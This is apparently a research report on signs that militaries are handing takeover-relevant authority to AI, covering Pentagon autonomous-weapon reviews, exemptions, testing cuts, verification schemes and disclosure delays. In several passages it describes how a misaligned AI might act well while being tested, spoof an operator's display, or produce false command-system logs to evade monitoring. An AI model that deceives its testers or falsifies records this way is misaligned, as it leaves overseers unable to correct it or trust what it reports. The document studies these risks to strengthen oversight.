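The last four rows are where a weapon could most easily avoid the review. If the Army waived the review for its drone that hunts for any tank in an area, Congress would hear within a month. If the Army instead described the drone as attacking only tanks that an operator had already selected, the drone would need no review and so no waiver. That description could be true when written and become false when a unit changed how it used the drone. Combatant commanders are supposed to prevent unapproved changes like this, but the law doesn't require them to report one to Congress.

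The directive tells officials to document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. A committee that asked for these internal records every year could see whether the exemptions were growing and whether the reasons for them were getting weaker.

### The missing revision

Officials could also avoid the review by rewriting the directive. The update that NSPM-11 ordered was due around September 3, but no new text seems to have become public by early December. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the Pentagon changed or whether it has finished.

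The simplest explanation is that the revision is late. The Pentagon may also have completed it and restricted who can read it, as it does with some other directives. If that revision took effect on September 3, the defense act for fiscal year 2024 would still have required the Pentagon to notify the committees by October 3. A member of Congress could clear up much of the uncertainty by saying whether the committees received a notice.

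People who follow the directive disagree about how worried to be. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that the department might "move so fast" that it changed policy without thinking through the consequences, and he wrote to Hegseth asking what changes were under consideration. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, is less concerned about the update because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. This is a good argument about malfunctions, since a drone that attacks the wrong vehicles is useless, but it is much less reassuring about misalignment. A misaligned AI could be very reliable for years, since good performance would be its best way to gain more authority.

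Revising the directive isn't a bad sign in itself. Its definitions need an update, though not an overhaul, as Just Security argued in July. The Pentagon could strengthen the review by extending it to the software that assigns tasks to many weapons. It may also have to add the new Autonomous Warfare Command to the organizations that must submit their weapons for review.

The changes that would matter most for takeover risk could be very short. The directive excludes "a specific type of target" from its definition of a specific target group. If a revision deleted that sentence and let an operator select "enemy tanks in this valley" as a group, the tank-hunting drone and every similar weapon would count as semi-autonomous. The directive would still require a review by the same three officials, but the review would apply to very few weapons. Deleting "operator-supervised" from the defensive exemptions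 would similarly narrow the review for air defense. Readers of a revised directive should therefore check the glossary and the list of exemptions before the review itself.

### Pressure to say yes

Hegseth's AI memorandum of January 2026 empowered a board to waive some internal requirements, which could offer another way around the senior review. The review is an internal requirement because it comes from a directive rather than a statute. But the directive gives the deputy secretary the power to waive the review, and there is no public evidence that the board has tried to do so.

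If the board did waive the review, it is unclear whether the Pentagon would have to tell Congress. The law covers any waiver "under" Directive 3000.09, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that this excludes a waiver under the January memorandum. The argument seems weak, since Congress plainly wanted to hear about weapons that skipped the review, but nobody could challenge it unless they learned of the waiver some other way. The Pentagon could remove the doubt by publishing a list of the requirements the board can't waive.

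An order on counter-drone weapons pressures reviewers more directly. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a September 28 memo told the officials who review and approve these weapons to treat any delay as an operational risk. The memo also ordered a single process for granting permission to run tested software on military networks, which should take days or weeks instead of months. Vincent also reports that a corrected copy of the guidance, dated November 5, tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that leads the effort.

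Suppose a safety officer gets 40 requests and thinks four of the weapons are unsafe. Denying those four would produce four reports to people whose job is to get such weapons into use quickly, while approving all 40 would produce none. The same kind of penalty for refusing can turn an officer's approval of a strike into a formality. It would be fairer, and not much more work, to also record approvals that led to accidents.

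The order probably has little effect on the senior review for now. Most counter-drone weapons defend bases and fire at machines, so they are exempt if an operator supervises them. A weapon guarding an unstaffed power station might not be exempt, because the exemption for fixed sites requires an installation "with personnel."

The corrected copy dropped a sentence about how lawyers would help coordinate "a fielding review." The deletion may be only clerical, even though it sounds alarming. A footnote describes it as removing references to a particular legal post, and "a fielding review" may never have meant the senior review. Lawyers still have to send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel, now through the task force's own legal advisor. The Pentagon didn't respond to questions about the change.

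The order responds to a real need, since drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, sometimes apparently in coordinated swarms. It would become a sign of takeover risk if the Pentagon applied the same rule to offensive weapons or to AI agents. Staff would soon raise fewer objections to new agents if the department logged every objection as a risk of inaction.

### Fewer people to check

A review also gets weaker when the officials lose the staff and test results they rely on, which can happen without a waiver or any change to the directive.

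In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how the Pentagon applies its guidelines for responsible AI. According to the report, the Pentagon has 378 reported uses of AI and too few people helping to make them safe. The office that manages the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February, and the report says the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the rest, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report.

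GAO also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. NPR reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, four said their requirements weren't aligned with the responsible AI guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment.

These answers call for some caution. Ten projects are a small share of 378, some were at an early stage, and at least some weren't weapons. The guidelines come from a memo and aren't binding. A careful team should also identify risks, so the six that did may have been the more responsible ones.

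The staff shortage affects the senior review more directly. Before approving a weapon that uses AI, the three officials have to verify that it is consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI and its responsible AI strategy. They presumably need expert advice on this. That advice could easily become a formality, because the office has three staff instead of the intended ten and the department has hundreds of projects. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by October 22.

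GAO also records that the AI office, whose head reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, now belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary is also one of the three officials in the first review. The move may help the office's experts work more closely with engineers, but if they think a weapon is unsafe, they now have to start by telling a boss whose job is to develop new technology.

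The testing office may matter even more. The director of operational test and evaluation approves test plans for major weapons, judges whether the tests were realistic, and directs further testing when the software changes. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang, though Congress can reject the request. The services also do much of their own testing, so the cut would not reduce testing by the same proportion.

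Cutting the testing office's budget would mean less testing by people who don't answer to the service that wants the weapon. If, for example, the office can study 30 weapons closely in a year, it might manage ten with a third of the money, while companies retrain their models every week. The three senior officials could still follow the rules and approve all 30, but for 20 of the weapons they would be relying mainly on what the service and the company told them.

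Weak testing would also help a misaligned AI directly. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, testers need time and skill to build situations it doesn't recognize. An underfunded office would probably cut that work first, because it is slow and usually finds nothing.

### The 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the existing review into law, along with standards for testing. This would mainly make the review harder to undo, because the secretary can change a directive and tell Congress a month later, but can't change a statute. The board that Hegseth created to waive internal requirements couldn't waive a statutory one unless the law allowed it. But the existing process lets the deputy secretary waive the review, so writing that process into law might preserve the waiver too.

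The bill would make the testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. Liang points out that the Pentagon wants to cut the same office's budget. If Congress approved both the bill and the cut, the office would have more duties and a third of its current budget.

The bill would also prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." This is one of the few clear prohibitions in American proposals on military AI, and a sensible one for limiting takeover risk. But it wouldn't stop an AI from influencing a launch in other ways, such as feeding false warnings to a president or changing where the missiles would go, because neither is a decision to launch. The committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate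 bill.

It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on July 14 (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but it is unclear whether that version has similar rules on autonomous weapons. House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill that had already stalled in the Senate.

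There is little sign of progress since then. *Defense, 2027*, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of a separate spending bill, still refers to the defense policy bill by its original Senate number. The spending bill's draft text is dated November 15, so this is weak evidence that the two chambers hadn't agreed on a final defense policy bill by then. If they don't pass one before this Congress ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start again.

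The delay is weak evidence about support for the AI rules, because Democrats in both chambers objected mainly to the war with Iran, and the Senate committee's Republican majority had accepted provisions that came largely from two Democrats. The final text would be a better sign. If negotiators dropped the statutory review or the nuclear ban but kept the money for drones, they would have done so at someone's request.

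### Why an exemption can matter more than a waiver

A waiver at least acknowledges that the weapon needed a review, and the Pentagon has to give Congress a reason for it and an expected end date. An exemption involves no such acknowledgment and never expires.

Exempting or reclassifying a whole type of weapon would probably remove many more weapons from review than waiving the review for one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the services develop 20 weapons over five years that would need the review under the current rules. A waiver for one of them leaves the other 19 under review. A new exemption for small attack drones might cover 12 of the 20, and every similar drone after that, with only one notice about a change of wording. If officials instead classed the same 12 as semi-autonomous, there would be no notice.

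A waiver is also weak evidence of delegation that could enable a takeover, because armies at war want weapons quickly whatever they think about AI. If waivers were twice as common among militaries with such delegation as among the rest, seeing one should raise the estimated probability of such delegation from 10% to about 18%. A permanent exemption for offensive weapons that run on general-purpose models would be stronger evidence, because a passing emergency would be a much less plausible explanation. If such exemptions were ten times as common among militaries with such delegation as among the rest, seeing one should raise the probability from 10% to about 53%.

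The contents of a waiver could change this assessment. A waiver that covered one type of drone for six months because of enemy jamming would hardly be a sign of takeover risk. One that covered software for commanding "unmanned systems" in general, for as long as the department needed it, would be among the strongest evidence available. The law requires the Pentagon to give Congress the details that would distinguish these cases, but nobody has to publish them.

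A loss of testing staff is harder to interpret, because governments cut offices for many reasons and a smaller staff is compatible with close human control of every strike. But it also makes the other evidence less trustworthy. If the Pentagon announced next year that it had reviewed 15 autonomous weapons and granted no waivers, that would be good news only if the testers had the time and independence to fail one.

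## What outsiders can see and how soon

All four signs are changes to orders, software, accounts or reviews, and governments can keep such changes secret for months or even decades. A sign's usefulness therefore depends partly on how likely outsiders are to learn of it and how long that takes.

### Why autonomy is hard to see

Arms inspectors traditionally count objects, such as missiles or tanks, but autonomy is not an object they can count. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that the same armed vehicle can attack under remote control or under its own computer's control, and that only the software differs. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) adds that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely.

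A change of orders can be even harder to detect than a change of settings, because a commander can tell officers to approve whatever the software proposes without changing the software.

Inspecting the software in advance would not solve the problem. Altmann expects armed forces to reject such inspections as far too intrusive, and a government that allowed one could upload a different version soon afterward. The workshop report *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that efforts to detect misuse of AI by other countries have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. But outsiders who know how many chips a country owns can estimate how much AI it could run while learning almost nothing about what it lets that AI do.

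Behavior in battle offers some clues. Kallenborn suggests watching for weapons that react faster than a person could, or for hundreds of drones that adapt to events together. Large numbers alone prove little, since the drones could be following GPS routes programmed before launch. Speed is also a poor guide to how much authority the weapon has. A very fast reaction suggests that nobody approved that particular shot, but a commander may have approved attacks in that area an hour earlier, with a time limit.

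### The Kargu-2 dispute

In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya, apparently in 2020. According to Just Security, the drones identified and attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out all of the drone's precision strikes in full. Kallenborn reports that Turkey's top defense industry official also denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology.

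The missing data connection does not show whether the drone chose its own target. An operator could have picked a truck on the screen before the link failed, leaving the drone to follow it, which the Pentagon would call semi-autonomous. The operator could also have sent the drone to search an area with no particular target in mind, which would make it autonomous. The wreckage might look the same in both cases, and "remotely engaged" could describe either. The operator's screen recording and the drone's logs would probably show which happened, but neither seems to have become public in more than five years.

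The Kargu-2 matters little for takeover risk, since any authority it had would have lasted one flight at most. But the case is a discouraging sign of how much outsiders can establish, because investigators knew the weapon, the war and roughly who the victims were, and still could not show whether a person had chosen the targets.

### Records that would show who decided

In 2013, Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed that inspectors check who controlled each attack after it happened, instead of trying to prove what a weapon can do. Their proposal appeared in *Working Paper #2* of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want to restrict autonomous weapons. They call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, and they ask for tamper-proof evidence that a person was in the loop, not merely on the loop.

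Altmann's 2024 version works like this:

1. During an attack, a "black box" at the control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and commander. Another black box on the drone records when it fires.
2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that nobody can convert back into the record. If someone later changes even one bit of the record, it will produce a different code.
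3. The station stores its code and the time in a separate "glass box." Immediately after the attack, it also sends them to the drone, which stores a copy. The station's time must be earlier than the drone's. The copy on the drone is evidence that the two were in contact.
4. International inspectors collect the codes on regular visits or over a secure connection. The codes reveal nothing about the battle.
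5. Months later, the inspectors choose some attacks, either at random or because something looked suspicious, and ask for the full records. They compute the codes again and check that they match.

A drone that explodes on impact would have to send its data to the station before impact. A swarm might look suspicious if it splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control.

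Altmann argues that the extra cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote attacks. But engineers still have to develop and test the scheme, and researchers have to study how a government might cheat. ICRAC's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* argues that the threat of such checks should be enough to deter governments from using autonomous weapons. That seems optimistic, since a government fighting for survival may not care much about a later inspection.

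The larger obstacle is getting governments to agree. According to CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, the basic difficulty with all arms control is that the openness that would reassure a rival might also reveal weaknesses to it. Even governments that sign agreements often avoid inspections. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight.

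These records could be even more useful for detecting nominal human approval than for detecting autonomy. They would show what information an officer had and how long the officer looked at it. If 500 records showed officers approving strikes after a few seconds each, there would be little reason to trust an assurance that humans make every decision.

The scheme has a serious gap against a misaligned AI. A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the software computed the hash, but the record could have been false from the start. An AI that controlled the operator's screen could display an enemy tank where there was a friendly one, and the black box would preserve the false picture. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a similar case, in which an AI in a nuclear command system produces convincing logs of proper safety checks while its actual reasoning leads toward a launch. Recorders would be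 much safer if they took some data directly from the cameras, on hardware the AI could not alter. They would also have to cover more than attacks, since an AI could gain an advantage by moving drones away or closing an administrator's account.

Other proposals focus on the weapon itself. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes checking whether a system contains AI chips and which parts they control, hashing the approved software so that inspectors can detect changes, and monitoring the radiation the electronics give off. These methods could help enforce a ban on autonomous drones. They would be less useful against the agent that best fits the five conditions for takeover-relevant delegation, because it could run on a server hundreds of kilometers away and send orders to drones that contain no AI chips.

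### How long past changes stayed secret

No military is known to have given a general-purpose AI standing authority over many weapons. The best available guide to whether and when a government would disclose such a step is how governments have disclosed other changes in who may use force, though most of those changes gave the authority to people.

| Change | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | How they learned | Delay |
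|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower gives top commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in emergencies | Late 1959 | March 1998 | Declassified documents | About 38 years |
| Obama's rules for drone strikes outside war zones | May 2013 | Summary a day later; text in August 2016 | White House summary, then a lawsuit | 1 day for the summary, over 3 years for the text |
| Trump's looser drone-strike rules | October 2017 | Outline in September 2017; text in spring 2021 | Press reports, then lawsuits | None for the outline, about 3.5 years for the text |
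| Kargu-2 attacks in Libya without an operator, if they happened | 2020 | March 2021 | UN experts | About a year |
| Biden's stricter drone-strike rules | October 2022 | Outline the same month; text in mid-2023 | Press reports, then a lawsuit | Days for the outline, about 9 months for the text |
| Israel lets mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike | October 7, 2023 | December 26, 2024 | Interviews with soldiers and officials | Over 14 months |
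| US targeting doctrine gives AI a larger role | April 2026 | June 2026 | Leaked documents | About 2 months |

Eisenhower's decision is the closest precedent for standing authority, because it let commanders use nuclear weapons under specified conditions without a new order from the president. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) announced the first documents to prove it. Fuller versions came out only after appeals to a government panel. The Archive reported that the panel, in its latest decisions, had overruled the Defense Department and other agencies on 81 of 96 documents. So even after the Cold War, the agencies were trying to withhold material that the panel thought the public could see. The papers also show that presidents treated defense differently from attack, much as the Pentagon now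 does with autonomous weapons. They would authorize almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances.

Israel's order shows how fast authority can change in a war. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, says the military gave mid-ranking officers the new authority immediately after the Hamas attack. According to Country News, the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed. Outsiders could see the effects long before the order became public. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, says in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* that it had documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, and that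 the Times used its data. Those deaths were a reason to suspect that the rules had changed, though heavier bombing under the old rules could also have caused many of them.

In the table, the median delay is about two months for the first outline of a change and over 14 months for the fullest account so far. The outline is often not enough to judge takeover risk. Reporters may learn that a military has "expanded the role of AI" without learning whether the permission expires, and that detail could separate a routine rule from an alarming one.

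Known cases also understate how long secret changes typically stay secret, because the table leaves out those that are still secret. Suppose a military made ten secret changes two years ago. Four came out after six months on average, and six are still secret. Averaging only the known cases gives a delay of six months, but the true average is at least 16.8 months, because the other six changes have already stayed secret for 24. Recent cases lower the estimate further, because a change made in April 2026 that is public by December cannot have taken more than eight months to come out, however long such changes usually take.

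The seven cases are also a poor sample, because they were chosen partly for being well known and they leave out rules that governments publish at once, such as the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The table is therefore a guide only to changes that a government wanted to hide, and for those changes outsiders should expect little or no lead time.

### What each kind of source can reveal

No single source covers all four signs well, so an observer has to combine several.

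| Source | Rules of engagement | Agents that task weapons | Access to command networks | Review of autonomous weapons | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published directives | Little | Definitions and general limits | General security rules | The criteria and exemptions | Practice may differ from the text |
| Laws and reports to Congress | Little | Required safeguards and incidents | Little | Waivers and changes to the rules | Bills can fail, and notices can stay private |
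| Budgets | Nothing | The size of programs | Spending on software and servers | Cuts to testing | Secret programs are missing, and old spending can look new |
| Solicitations | Hints about the operator's role | The functions officials want | The connections officials want | Little | Officials may never get what they ask for |
| Exercises | Who approves attacks in practice | How many drones one person runs | Whether software sends orders | Little | Organizers can stage them |
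| Company claims | Little | What a product might do | Which models a military uses | Little | Companies exaggerate |
| Wreckage | Little | Little, if the agent runs elsewhere | Whether the drone could receive orders | Functions that nobody had announced | It shows what a weapon could do, not its orders |
| Leaks | The actual orders | Settings and user permissions | What particular accounts may do | Unannounced waivers | They are partial, and the source may have a motive |

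Budgets are the easiest source to follow and among the least informative. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon has allocated at least $75 billion to AI programs since 2016. That total leaves out secret programs and those where the use of AI is unclear, so it could omit the most worrying spending.

Solicitations are usually the best early source, because officials have to tell companies what they want. In August 2026 the Air Force publicly asked companies for a system to replace its "manual, human-intensive" way of classifying information. In an October memo, the deputy defense secretary ordered a pilot of such a system, and Lawrence reports that the memo allows six months to start using it on a small scale. The August notice therefore gave outsiders about two months' warning of the decision and up to eight months' warning of the first use. If the pilot works, the system is eventually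 meant to become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions.

Wreckage can sometimes help show whether a drone acted on its own. Kallenborn writes that a drone's apparent inability to receive remote commands is strong evidence that it did, while the absence of an AI chip is strong evidence that it lacked autonomous capabilities. Finding an AI chip is much weaker evidence of autonomy, because the chip might only help the drone stay on a target that a person picked. Militaries can also make wreckage harder to analyze by encrypting the software or making the drone destroy itself.

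Official statements can be accurate and still reveal little. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to CNN, and Pentagon spokesmen have repeatedly said that the military's use of AI follows the law. But CNN adds that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a military may use AI, so a promise to follow it rules out little. Amoussou reports that an official was more specific, saying that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The new targeting doctrine allows AI to initiate some actions, but the official's statement would still be accurate as long as those actions stop short of the strike.

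Most rules of engagement are likely to become public only through leaks. Leaks have also exposed weapons programs, such as a secret effort to turn jet skis into autonomous weapons, which the Carnegie Endowment credits Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson with revealing. How quickly a document leaks seems to depend on how many people handle it and how much trouble they could get into. The November 30 memo on Autonomous Warfare Command went to senior leaders across the department, and Vincent reported on it two days later. An order for one headquarters to stop approving individual strikes would have far fewer readers, and they would risk prison for sharing it.

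Congress could get better evidence by asking the Pentagon for it. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft defense bill would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills." An honest assessment would help show whether units could still work without the software, which is one of the hardest of the five conditions to judge from outside.

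### The order in which signs appear

Programs that need new equipment should produce public signs in a rough order. Budgets and new commands would appear first, because a military has to fund the program and put someone in charge of it. Solicitations and network agreements would follow, as the military tells companies what to build and connects their software to its networks. Waivers and new rules of engagement would come last, because the military doesn't need them until it has a weapon to use.

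The US record of 2025 and 2026 supports only part of this.

| When | What happened | Expected stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The Pentagon requests $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 | Early |
| July 2025 | It announces awards to four AI companies | Middle |
| January 2026 | It starts Agent Network, Swarm Forge and a contest for software to direct fleets | Middle |
| March 2026 | Maven gets stable funding as a program of record | Early |
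| April 2026 | The Pentagon approves its new targeting doctrine, which leaks in June | Late |
| May 2026 | It announces agreements with eight companies for classified networks | Middle |
| June 2026 | The White House orders an update of Directive 3000.09 | Late |
| By early July 2026 | Hegseth orders a single manager for unmanned systems | Early |
| September 2026 | Hegseth announces Autonomous Warfare Command | Early |
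| By early December 2026 | No waiver or updated directive is public | Late |

The budget request reported by the Brennan Center fits the expected order. So do the 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which Klare (2026) puts at $200 million each. The awards came six months before the January projects and ten months before the classified network agreements. Maven is a special case because the military was already using it in every combatant command when the deputy secretary promised it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

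The new organizations came much later than expected. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported on the single manager almost a year after the AI awards, and the new command followed three months later. This delay makes sense because leaders tend to reorganize once they have several overlapping programs. A new command is therefore better treated as a sign that the work is well under way than as an early warning.

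The doctrine also came about five months before the announcement of the command that might apply it, which suggests that doctrine can be written before the equipment is finished. A Joint Staff representative said the revision was the result of several years of work, according to Amoussou.

A better order for the United States would put budgets, contracts and solicitations first, doctrine and revisions of the directive next, and new commands after that. Waivers and rules of engagement still seem likely to come last, but this is hard to check from the public record. An observer would see no waivers whether the Pentagon had granted none or had granted several and told only Congress, so successful secrecy would make the prediction look correct even if it were wrong.

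Some delegation would skip the early stages. A military that already owns drones that can attack on their own could delegate attacks to them with only a change of settings and an order, without a budget line or solicitation. War makes this more likely, as Israel showed by changing its rules within hours. Observers should therefore track which existing weapons have an unused autonomous mode, because a military could turn it on without the usual warning signs.

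### China and Russia

Most of the evidence comes from the United States because it publishes the most, and its press and courts reveal some of what the government doesn't publish. A ranking of countries by number of public signs would therefore mostly measure their openness.

Outsiders seem able to learn more about American military AI contracts than about Chinese ones. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses the terms of Google's classified agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon, which Reuters reported on April 28, 2026, citing The Information. The agreement permits "any lawful government purpose," but also states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore learn roughly what Google agreed to within weeks, while researchers in Washington seem to have nothing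 as detailed about a Chinese AI company's contract with the Chinese military.

What Americans hear about China and Russia often comes from those countries' rivals. Schogol reports a retired American general's claim that both countries aim to replace humans with AI, but there is no document to support it. The claim may be right, but American officers have an obvious reason to believe and say it, because it strengthens the case for moving faster on AI at home.

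For Russia, the war in Ukraine provides unusually good physical evidence. Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, and they lose so many that investigators have plenty to study. From the wreckage, investigators can judge with moderate confidence what Russian drones can do by themselves. They can tell much less about who decides when to launch them, as the conflicting accounts of the V2U show, and almost nothing about whether an AI agent has access to a Russian command network. Many of these finds also come from Ukraine's intelligence service, which is not a neutral source.

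Russia has set out its views in papers for UN talks on autonomous weapons, where it has opposed a new treaty. It does not seem to have published anything like Directive 3000.09, which names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists exemptions. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Russia has a comparable review, or whether it had waived one.

China has not fought a major war in decades, so outsiders have little wreckage to examine. They rely on white papers, statements to the UN, articles in military journals, parades and Chinese military units' purchasing notices. The notices are probably the most useful for the second sign, agents that assign tasks to weapons, because they describe what a unit wants to buy. They have the same weakness as American solicitations, and the most sensitive purchases presumably never appear. Journal articles are weaker evidence, since an officer who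 argues for letting machines decide may be trying to change a policy that forbids it.

China's clearest public statement on autonomous weapons is a 2022 paper for the UN talks. It describes an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human control for its whole task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently must have all five traits to count as unacceptable. If so, China could give an AI agent standing authority over thousands of drones without contradicting the paper, as long as the agent had an off switch. The paper does show that Chinese officials have considered machines that develop beyond what their makers intended, which Directive 3000.09 covers only briefly, when it discusses testing.

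In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is welcome, but it includes no means of verification and does not cover conventional forces.

On present evidence, outsiders can have moderate confidence that both countries want more autonomy in their weapons, but only low confidence in any claim about their rules of engagement or their AI's access to command networks. The lack of alarming reports is little reassurance. If outsiders would detect the sign in the earlier worked example only one time in 50, not detecting it should lower a 10% estimate only to about 9.9%.
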